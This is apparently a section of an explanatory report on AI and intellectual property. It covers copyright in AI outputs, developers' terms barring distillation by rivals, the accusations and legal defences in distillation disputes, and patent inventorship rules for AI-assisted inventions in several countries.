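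Companies would owe a levy on revenue even if they made no profit. If a start-up with $10 million of revenue has costs of $12 million, a 3 percent levy raises its loss from $2 million to $2.3 million. Governments could exempt the first few million dollars of revenue at little cost to the fund, since most of the money would come from a handful of large developers. Open Future would also exempt research and the release of open-source models until somebody sells access to them. A hospital could then run a free model on its own computers without paying, while a cloud company that sold access to the same model would owe the levy.

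## Copyright in what models produce

Payment schemes for creators take a share of what AI developers earn. Customers also make money by selling the pictures, text and code they produce with the models. How much they can charge depends partly on whether they can stop other people from copying this work, and American copyright law protects only the parts that a person created.

### The human author requirement

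Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in Thaler v. Perlmutter. The office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later case, summarises the court's reasoning. The length of copyright depends on when the author dies, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Neither rule makes sense for a machine. A company can own what its employees create, but a human being must have created it "in the first instance".

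On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That ended his case, but the Court could still consider the human author requirement in another one, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Because Thaler had credited the machine alone, the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute for a work to qualify for copyright.

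The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, that existing law was adequate to handle copyright in AI outputs and that each work needed its own assessment.

| What a person does | What she can own |
|---|---|
| Uses AI to assist her own creative work | The work she creates |
| Only writes prompts, however detailed | Nothing in the picture |
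| Gives the AI her own drawing to rework | Whatever remains visible of her drawing |
| Selects and arranges AI pictures, for example in a comic | The selection and arrangement, but not each picture |
| Edits an AI picture | Her changes, if they are creative enough |

*Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes the Office as excluding prompts because they work as instructions that convey unprotected ideas. The Office limited this conclusion to "current generally available technology".

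Jason Allen is challenging the U.S. Copyright Office in a federal court in Colorado over its refusal to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, his picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen entered prompts into the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times, chose among the results, touched up his favourite in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office was willing to register his edits if he disclaimed the underlying AI image, but he insisted on registering the whole picture.

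The Office compares Allen to a client who tells programmers what her company needs and leaves the coding to them. Courts have refused to treat such clients as authors. They have accepted as an author a person who gave a printer such exact directions that the printer only had to carry them out. Allen's prompts determined far less of the result than those directions did, since each picture also depended on Midjourney's training data and on the random noise it started from. A comparison with photography helps Allen more. A photographer doesn't control every leaf in a landscape, and may take hundreds of shots to get one good one. But she decides where to stand and what to include in the frame, while Allen could only ask Midjourney for what he wanted.

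The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Another law firm, McBrayer, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter. The judge must interpret the Copyright Act independently but largely defer to the Copyright Office on the facts. He could therefore accept the Office's finding that Allen's prompts did not control the picture, and leave undecided how the law applies to newer tools, which follow detailed instructions much more closely than Midjourney did in 2022.

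### China and the United Kingdom

The Beijing Internet Court upheld copyright in an AI-made image in Li v. Liu in November 2023. Li had made a portrait of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and Liu, a blogger, used it without permission to illustrate a poem. As Cooper and colleagues explain, the court held that Li's extensive prompting and adjustments to the software's settings showed enough intellectual investment and personal expression to qualify. It awarded Li 500 yuan, about $70. A court in Changshu later upheld copyright in a picture of a heart-shaped balloon that its creator had made with Midjourney and edited in Photoshop.

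Chinese courts don't protect every AI image. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim over pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because she could not show that she had made original choices in producing them. The Chinese and American rules both depend on what the person contributed, but American authorities would probably not have accepted the prompts and settings that the Beijing court credited to Li. A Czech court took a stricter view in 2023, denying copyright in an image from the generator DALL-E because the AI, rather than the plaintiff, had created it.

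The United Kingdom protects some works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the creation of a computer-generated work as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. With a modern image generator, that person could be the user who asked for the picture or the developer who built the model. In 2006 an English judge ruled that the programmer of a pool video game, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. The ruling is a weak guide to generative AI, because a player who aims a cue has much less influence on the picture than someone who describes it in detail.

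The British government decided in 2022 to keep section 9(3). In December 2024 it consulted on abolishing the provision, noting that few people seemed to use it. The provision was still law when the government reported to Parliament on copyright and AI in March 2026, and removing it would take new legislation.

### Who gains from 10,000 illustrations

Suppose a company makes 10,000 illustrations with AI and offers them for sale. Each costs $1 to make, including the time of the employee who picks the good ones.

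If nobody owns copyright in the illustrations a company makes with AI, anyone who gets hold of them can copy and sell them. The company could charge $5 for a picture, but a rival could buy it once and sell copies for 5 cents each. A contract can forbid the buyer from doing this, but it does not bind a stranger who finds the picture online. The company can still earn money by making pictures to order, or by using them in a product that people buy for other reasons, such as a language course.

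If a company owns the copyright in an AI-generated picture, it can stop others from copying it and sell licences. But if generating a picture costs $1, the company can't charge much more than that for an ordinary picture of a cat, because customers can generate their own. Copyright doesn't prevent this, since it covers copying and not independent creation. Ownership is worth much more if the cat becomes a popular mascot. It can also hurt other artists, because somebody could spend $1 million generating a million pictures and then accuse anyone who draws something similar of infringement. Courts would require proof of copying, but an illustrator might pay a settlement to avoid the legal fees.

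If the developer owns the copyright, a company that makes illustrations with the developer's model needs permission to sell them. Competition between developers should keep the price of permission low, and many developers already give their customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. A company that doesn't agree on rights in advance is in a weaker position. If it has already printed a book and replacing the pictures would cost $20,000, a developer with equal bargaining power could demand $10,000 for permission.

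Human illustrators have to compete with the $1 picture under all three rules, but ownership affects what they can charge customers who need exclusive rights. Suppose a newsletter is happy to use a picture that others also use, while a toy maker would pay $120 extra for a new character that nobody else may copy. Both find AI pictures as good as human ones. If the developer owns the copyright, it allows ordinary use for free but charges $30 for exclusive rights.

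| Who owns AI outputs | Who can copy the 10,000 pictures | Who can charge for copying | Most the newsletter would pay a human illustrator | Most the toy maker would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Anyone | Nobody | Almost nothing | $121 |
| The user | Those the company permits | The company | $1 | $1 |
| The developer | Those the developer permits | The developer | $1 | $31 |

Denying copyright in AI outputs therefore helps illustrators who design characters, logos and book covers, but not those who sell pictures to fill a page. Even the $121 is probably too high, because the toy maker could instead pay an illustrator $40 to rework a $1 AI picture. It could own the changes, and rivals who saw only the finished toy would find it hard to copy the AI's part alone. An illustrator could then charge at most about $41 for a completely new character.

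Some customers will also hide their use of AI. Allen's application did not mention Midjourney, and the Copyright Office found out only because his picture had attracted national media attention. The Office has registered thousands of works made with the help of AI, but it relies mainly on what applicants disclose. An owner can lose the registration if the application was knowingly false, but only if someone discovers it.

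### How output copyright interacts with free training

Copyright in outputs makes AI-made work more profitable, so it can draw creators away from the human work that future AI models need. Yang and Zhang's model covers both this effect and the rule on training.

An example shows how the two rules interact. An illustrator can spend $60 drawing a picture by hand and sell it for $100, or spend $5 making one with AI. The AI picture sells for $20 if anyone may copy it and for $70 if she owns the copyright. If developers must pay for training data, she gets another $30 for the hand-drawn picture but nothing for the AI picture, because it would not improve the next model.

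| Her profit | No copyright in AI pictures | Copyright in AI pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Free training | $40 by hand, $15 with AI | $40 by hand, **$65 with AI** |
| Paid training | $70 by hand, $15 with AI | $70 by hand, $65 with AI |

She stops drawing by hand only when training is free and AI pictures have copyright. Yang and Zhang similarly find that when training data are scarce, generous fair use may be the better policy only if AI-made works get weak protection. They also find that strong protection for AI-made works can slow AI development.

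Her choice matters less while developers still have unused older works to train on. Once those run out, training on works without paying for them saves developers money at first but can leave them with too little to train on later. Consumers then get fewer human works and worse AI.

On this analysis, the United States is in a better position to allow free training than a country that protects AI images generously. This holds only if human work alone improves models. If images that people make with AI and carefully select turn out to be good training data, copyright in them could encourage useful work instead of displacing it.

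### Outputs that resemble protected characters

Owning the copyright in an AI picture does not protect a company from an infringement claim if the picture copies somebody else's work. American copyright covers distinctive characters as well as individual drawings, and users may be liable even if they didn't intend to copy.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued a few months later. The studios allege that a prompt as short as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produces a close copy of the *Star Wars* character (Naraghi, *Major Studios Strike Back*). According to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used that didn’t* (2026), they object to Midjourney both copying their characters in training and distributing them to subscribers. Unlike the writers who sued in Bartz and Kadrey, the studios can put the model's outputs next to their own work.

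Midjourney replies that it learns patterns and techniques from existing pictures as any artist does, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. It also says that it can't actively police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to report problems. If the user, not Midjourney, makes the copy, the studios need a claim of secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's infringement. The Supreme Court narrowed such liability for internet providers in March 2026, and Midjourney wants that claim dismissed. The studios answer that a company can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement, Law360 reports in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

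The judge had not ruled on Midjourney's request by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). In September the court approved an arrangement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copy should show how often the characters appeared in the training data.

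The same three studio groups are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 a federal judge in California found their claims of direct and secondary infringement plausible enough to proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports.

Owners of less famous work have a harder time. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make book covers derived from his pictures. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed his claims for now because he had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, the usual American test for infringement, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agreed in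 June to rehear a case that will probably change how its courts apply the test. But copying style alone is not infringement under any version of the test, and style is often what an illustrator's customers pay for.

### A test based on dependence

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Annie Liang and Jay Lu propose that an output should infringe a work if the model could not have produced the output without that work. Under this definition, an imitation of an artist's style could infringe even if it copied none of her pictures. An output that closely resembled one of her pictures could still be lawful if the model could have produced it from other works.

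Their simplest version treats works as points and assumes that a model can produce any blend of the works it has learned from. Suppose eleven works lie on a line, one at each whole number from 0 to 10. The model can then produce anything between 0 and 10. Without the work at 10 it could reach only 9, so outputs between 9 and 10 infringe that work. Outputs between 0 and 1 infringe the work at 0 for the same reason. Outputs from 1 to 9, which make up 80 percent of the range, are free to use because no single work is essential to producing them.

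Now an original artist adds a work at 30. The model can produce anything up to 30, but everything above 10 depends on her work. Only outputs from 1 to 10 remain free, which is 30 percent of the new range.

Liang and Lu prove that the long-run result depends on how often new works go far beyond existing ones. If they rarely do, the share of outputs that don't infringe approaches 100 percent as works accumulate, and individual creators lose almost all their claims. If major breakthroughs keep occurring, a substantial share of outputs can continue to infringe however large the collection becomes. Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction and commercial films may fit the first case, and literary fiction and avant-garde art the second.

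Creators can claim more as a group than separately. In the first example, the owner of the work at 9 has no claim alone, because the model could still reach 10 without it. Without both her work and the work at 10, the model could reach only 8. If the two owners claim together, they can therefore claim everything between 8 and 10, twice the total they could claim separately.

Retraining a model without the disputed work to measure the work's effect on an output is usually too expensive. Courts could instead rely on estimates of that effect from methods such as influence functions, or check whether other models that were not trained on the work produce similar outputs.

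Imitations are a more serious problem. Suppose somebody publishes an AI imitation of the original artist's work, at 29 on the line, and developers train on it. Without her work, the model could now reach 29 instead of 10, so her claim shrinks from 20 units to 1. Fan art could weaken Disney's claim over Yoda in the same way unless the test removed every picture of him at once. Liang and Lu acknowledge that few creators could prove dependence if the rule were adopted after imitations had flooded the market. They intend the rule to supplement the similarity test, so Disney could still sue over a recognisable Yoda, but an illustrator whose style thousands of people have already imitated might have no claim under either test.

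## Contracts over outputs and training on a rival's model

AI developers also lose income to imitation. A rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers. Copyright seldom prevents this because no person wrote the answers, so developers rely on contracts with their customers and on secrecy.

### What customers agree to

The table compares the terms of three companies that sell access to their models with Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

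| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the output? | The customer | The customer | Google claims no ownership | Users own the modified models they make |
| May customers train competing models on it? | No, with narrow exceptions | No | No | Yes, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
| Does the developer train on consumers' data? | Yes, unless they opt out | Yes, unless they opt out | Yes, unless they change their settings | Meta gets no data from people who run the model themselves |
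| Does it train on business customers' data? | Not by default | Only if they opt in | Not for paid access to its models | As above |

Customers own the output only in a limited sense. Anthropic gives consumers its rights in outputs, "if any", if they follow its terms (ConductAtlas, *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*). If the law recognises no copyright in a text, the customer gets little more than a promise that Anthropic won't claim it. OpenAI warns that other users may receive identical output (ConductAtlas, *OpenAI · Terms of Use (ROW)*).

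OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. The exceptions allow a bank, for example, to train a model that sorts its own emails, but not to sell a rival chatbot. Anthropic's *K12 Terms* for schools contain a similar ban. Because these companies sell general-purpose assistants, many products could count as competing.

Consumers get AI partly in exchange for their data. Anthropic's opt-out from training does not cover feedback or conversations flagged for safety review, according to ConductAtlas. Businesses get better terms, probably because many would otherwise refuse to upload confidential documents. Anthropic's commercial terms bar the company from training on business customers' content, though its *Service Specific Terms* let those customers volunteer content for training.

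Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. The overwhelming majority license the provider to use whatever users submit, often for virtually any purpose. A novelist who pastes in her manuscript may therefore give away the kind of permission that publishers have begun to sell. Virtually all also let the provider demand compensation from users who break, even by accident, their promise not to infringe copyright. Few people know what they have accepted. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users opened the terms.

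### What a follower gains from distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer gives the teacher many problems and trains the student to produce similar answers. The teacher can also write practice problems, clean training data or grade the student's work. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

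A follower that distils a rival's model pays for the answers but not for the research, failed experiments and expert labour behind them. A leading model can write a solution for a tiny fraction of what an expert would charge. The follower still needs engineers, computing power and a capable model of its own to train. Toner stresses that nobody can take a whole model through distillation.

### Accusations and answers

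OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap R1 model had just impressed the industry. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused people linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a still larger campaign. By September it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers and linked Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

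China's Ministry of Commerce called such American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-owned *Global Times* that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

American officials and companies did not always agree on whether a Chinese lab had distilled American models. In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation after the company released Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of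 distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

American companies learn from rivals' models too. Asked in a California court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered "Partly" and called distillation a general practice. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly banned distillation in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

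Nobody has measured how much distillation helps. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and said that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, CyberScoop reports. Toner had told senators in April that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The agencies may have good evidence of how often companies distil, but they can't infer from it how much worse the companies' models would be without distillation.

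### What the US government has done

Kratsios promised in an April memo to help American developers defend themselves. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he is concerned distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The day before the memo, a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish offenders.

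The administration has been more cautious about sanctions. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Listing them might not stop distillation, because the Commerce Department does not currently treat access to a model over the internet as an export it controls, according to CNAS.

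Developers' own defences may have had more effect. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. The Chinese developer Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model partly because of such safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

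### Whether a court would enforce the bans

A customer who trains a model that the developer's terms forbid breaks a contract. The developer can close the account, but to recover money it has to sue and prove a loss. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order over its terms. The contract also doesn't bind a company that finds a model's answers in a public article.

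Even a customer who accepted the terms may have a defence called preemption. The US Copyright Act overrides rights under state law that are equivalent to copyright, and contracts are a matter of state law. The argument has three steps:

1. Federal law leaves material without a human author free to copy.
2. A developer makes every customer accept a contract that forbids a kind of copying.
3. The contract thus recreates a right that federal law withheld, so courts should not enforce it.

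The Second Circuit accepted similar reasoning in 2022. Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics it mostly doesn't own, had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that the Copyright Act overrode the claim. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided Bartz, dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that collected X users' public posts, partly because X was trying to create a private copyright system.

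Other courts reason that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who agree to it. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of telephone listings sold on disc, even though it assumed nobody owned the listings. An AI developer is in a stronger position than Genius in one respect, because its customers sign up for a service and often pay for answers made to order. But its ban targets competitors, and Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce such bans than rules against harmful uses.

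McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that AI companies use contracts to claim exclusive control over learning that copyright law deliberately leaves free, and that judges should look closely at such terms before enforcing them. A broad ruling limiting such terms could also hurt publishers, because many websites forbid AI training in their terms of use. But publishers would still have copyright in their articles, while developers would have none in their models' answers.

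Trade secret law protects a model's parameters well against someone who steals the file. The law is less certain to cover distillation, because a developer sells its outputs openly and American law lets competitors study a product to learn how it works. But obtaining a secret by misrepresentation is unlawful, so a developer would have a stronger case against a competitor that used false identities. Toner thinks distillation could be unlawful to the extent that it recreates a competitor's training data. A 2020 insurance case supports this view. In it, the Eleventh Circuit held that copying millions of quotes from a public website could misappropriate the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

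Copyright in the parameters would not help much against distillation, since a student model has parameters of its own. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such copyright exists, because an automated process sets the parameters and they serve a function instead of expressing anything. A developer could argue that its parameters are a protected compilation of its training data, but this would support rightsholders who say that the model contains copies of their works. Meta did send copyright notices to websites that hosted leaked parameters of its first Llama model, but gave up as the file spread and some recipients objected.

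The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information on a computer don't break this law merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose, so a customer with a genuine account who distils a model in breach of the terms probably doesn't break it. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may break the Act and may also be wire fraud. American judgments are hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States.

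### The charge of inconsistency

AI developers say they may train on other people's work without permission, yet they forbid others to train on their models' outputs. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this, as quoted in SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025). Judge Alsup thought people are free to use what Claude learned from books about writing. If so, it is hard to see why they should be less free to teach another model the same things using Claude's outputs.

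Anthropic replies that distillation is legitimate in itself, and that it objects to the use of fake accounts and the breach of its terms. Someone who buys a novel doesn't agree to any such terms with its author. Developers can also cite the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross, which competed directly with Westlaw. A distilled assistant likewise competes directly with the model whose outputs it was trained on, while an assistant trained on novels is mostly used for things that don't compete with them.

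The argument about competition is weaker than it looks, because Ross copied copyrighted material. The argument about promises is stronger, but it applies to developers as well. They can consistently hold that learning is free and that people must keep their agreements, but they would then have to respect the terms of any website where they had agreed not to collect training data. Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries also make it harder for the company to argue that only its rivals obtained material improperly.

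### If the bans hold or fail

Suppose a leading developer spends $600 million on a model that is worth $20 to each of 100 million customers. Several followers offer models worth $8 to each customer, or $16 if they can distil the leader's model. Serving a customer costs any company $2, and competition between the followers keeps their price at $2.

Without distillation, a customer gains $6 by choosing a follower, so the leader can charge at most $14. With distillation, that gain rises to $14, and the leader can charge at most $6. The totals below leave out the followers' development costs.

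| | Leader's price | Users' gain | Leader's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban holds | $14 | $600 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| Followers catch up halfway through the model's life | $14, then $6 | $1 billion | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| Followers catch up at launch | $6 | $1.4 billion | −$200 million | $1.2 billion |
| The leader expects this and builds nothing | None | $600 million | 0 | $600 million |

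Once the model exists, distillation only moves money from the leader to users. If followers can catch up at launch, the leader has no reason to build the next model, and users end up no better off than under the ban. If catching up takes half the model's life, the leader still makes a profit and users gain $400 million more than under the ban. Users therefore do best somewhere between a perfect ban and no ban, at a point that depends on how long a leader needs to recover its costs. American chip controls also make followers take longer to catch up. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times.

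A ban preserves less income when several companies share the lead. If a second developer had independently built an equally good model, competition between the two could push the price well below $14 even if no follower distilled either model.

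## Patents on inventions made with AI

A company that uses a model to invent something faces the same problem as the model's developer, because rivals can copy the result for much less than it cost to produce. A patent is a stronger defence than copyright or a contract, since it binds even people who invented the same thing independently. An applicant for a US patent has to meet five requirements, and AI complicates each of them.

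| Requirement | What it means | Where AI strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Human inventor | A person formed the idea of the invention | A model may supply the idea |
| Eligible subject matter | The invention is more than an abstract idea, law of nature or natural phenomenon | Machine learning rests on mathematics, and courts treat formulas as abstract ideas |
| Novelty | Nobody has already made the same thing public | Models can describe millions of possible inventions cheaply |
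| Non-obviousness | A person with ordinary skill in the field would not have found it obvious | Ordinary researchers can find far more with AI |
| Disclosure | The applicant explains how to make and use the invention | A model can suggest thousands of variants that nobody has made |

### The American rule on inventors

Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case over his machine's picture, applied for patents on a drinks container and an emergency light, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. In August 2022 the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, ruled against him in Thaler v. Vidal. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. Sterne Kessler's *Thaler v. Vidal* notes that the court had already ruled out companies and governments as inventors, and that it left open whether people can patent what they invent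 with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, according to National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Holds That AI Cannot Be an “Inventor”* (2023).

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) addressed the open question in February 2024, in USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). It borrowed the Pannu factors, which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. Each person must:

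1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work;
2. contribute something of reasonable quality compared with the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventor.

Under the 2024 guidance, at least one person had to contribute significantly to every claim in the patent. Claims are the numbered statements that define what the owner can stop others from doing. Finnegan quotes the guidance's principle that someone who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor, although the way she writes her prompt could count as a significant contribution.

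The USPTO withdrew all of its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. It reasoned in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) that the Pannu factors apply only between people, not to one person working with AI. Examiners should instead ask whether that person conceived the invention, that is, formed in her mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A goal or a research plan is not enough. She must know every element of what she claims clearly enough that making it would take only ordinary skill and no extensive research. The Office compares AI to laboratory equipment or a research database.

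Read literally, the new test is harder to meet for a researcher working alone. Suppose she works out half of a new battery design and a model works out the rest. In 2024 she could qualify by contributing significantly, but now she must have conceived the whole battery. The Office clearly didn't intend to make patents harder to get. Rich and Borella (2025) describe the new test as a shift in emphasis after a change of administration, with examiners applying the same case law more generously. The new guidance also cites rulings that let inventors use the "services, ideas, and aid of others". An examiner could therefore treat the model's half as part of the researcher's own conception once she has understood and adopted it.

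### A protein designed after a one-line request

In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had designed working protein binders (Ellis-Taitt, 2026, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*). A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. Suppose a researcher asks a model to "design a protein that blocks this receptor" and gets 100 sequences. Laboratory tests show that ten bind to the receptor, and she applies for a patent on the best one.

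Suppose a researcher asks an AI model for a protein that does a particular job, and the model gives her a sequence. When she typed the request, she had a goal but no idea of the sequence, so she had not yet conceived the protein. She can argue that she conceived it when she read the answer, because she could then describe the protein exactly, and that it doesn't matter where she got the idea. But if a colleague had given her the finished sequence, the colleague would be the inventor. It is hard to see why reading the same sequence on a screen should make her the inventor just because the law doesn't recognise the machine as one.

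The laboratory tests may not help her qualify as an inventor. The definition of conception in the guidance comes from a 1994 case about AZT, the first HIV drug. Government scientists had shown that AZT worked against the virus in human cells, but the court did not accept them as joint inventors on most of the patents, because the company's scientists already had the idea. By the same logic, confirming that a model's protein works does not make someone its inventor.

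Her case would be stronger if she had chosen which part of the receptor to block, set detailed requirements for the protein or redesigned it after the tests. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises similar advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody. Giving an AI model the genetic data of particular cancer patients and asking for genes that meet set criteria is good evidence of human conception. A request for every possible treatment is good evidence only if a person then does creative selection or testing. The researcher could also try to patent a use of the protein, such as treating a disease she was the first to link to the receptor.

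She would probably get her patent anyway. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and examiners don't normally see an applicant's conversations with a model. But if she sued a competitor, the competitor could demand those records and use them to attack the patent.

### Why the guidance may not save a patent

USPTO guidance sets out how examiners should handle applications, but Congress has not given the Office a general power to make binding rules about who counts as an inventor, and judges interpret the Patent Act for themselves. According to 商傳媒, courts had not ruled on the new approach by mid-November 2026.

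A Federal Circuit ruling in April 2026, Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties, made errors in naming inventors riskier for patent owners. Baker Botts' *Patent Invalidity Due to Incorrect Inventorship* explains that Fortress had left two employees of a supplier off its patents. It later added one but couldn't find the other. An owner can correct the list of inventors only if the people concerned get notice and a chance to be heard. Fortress couldn't meet that condition for the missing employee, so the court held the patents invalid.

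An owner whose invention came entirely from AI would be worse off than Fortress. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) points out that there would be no missing inventor to look for, since the law does not allow AI as an inventor. Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people did conceive. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes a further problem for teams, whose records may show plenty of human activity but not which person had the idea.

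A company accused of infringement, or anyone else who wants to copy a patented invention, may therefore have good reason to argue that the AI model was a true joint inventor. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* observes that winning this argument would invalidate the patent without earning the model any recognition. Patent owners thus have good reason to describe AI as only a tool.

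Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that buyers and investors should discount AI-assisted inventions for the risk of losing their patents in court. If a patent would be worth $400 million with a clear human inventor, a 25 percent chance of losing it lowers its value to $300 million. A competitor could use the same risk to bargain for a cheaper licence.

### DABUS in other countries

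Thaler filed similar applications around the world, and most patent offices and courts also told him that an inventor must be human. Singh, Sareen and Joshi report in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that the United States, the EU and India all have this requirement. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) adds that China's patent office takes the same position.

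| Place | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Patent Office | Legal Board of Appeal, December 2021 | An inventor must be a person with legal capacity |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, December 2023 | An inventor must be human, and owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to its inventions |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025 | An inventor must be human |
| Australia | Full Federal Court, April 2022 | An inventor must be human, reversing a 2021 ruling for Thaler |
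| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, June 2024 | Thaler could name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, June 2025 | DABUS could not be the inventor, but Thaler could |
| South Africa | Patent office, 2021 | Granted a patent that names DABUS |

South Africa's grant carries little weight because its patent office did not examine whether applications met the main legal requirements. The German and Swiss rulings matter more to companies because they allow a person who set the AI to work to be named as an inventor. The protein researcher could prove that more easily than she could prove she conceived the invention, so she might keep her patent in Germany but lose it in the United States.

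An applicant who names an AI system as an inventor abroad can also lose her original filing date when she applies in the United States. Someone who files in one country normally has a year to file in others and keep the first date, which protects her against anyone who publishes or files in between. The USPTO won't honour that date if the first application named only an AI system. If it also named a person, the American application must list only that person.

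### Patents on AI methods

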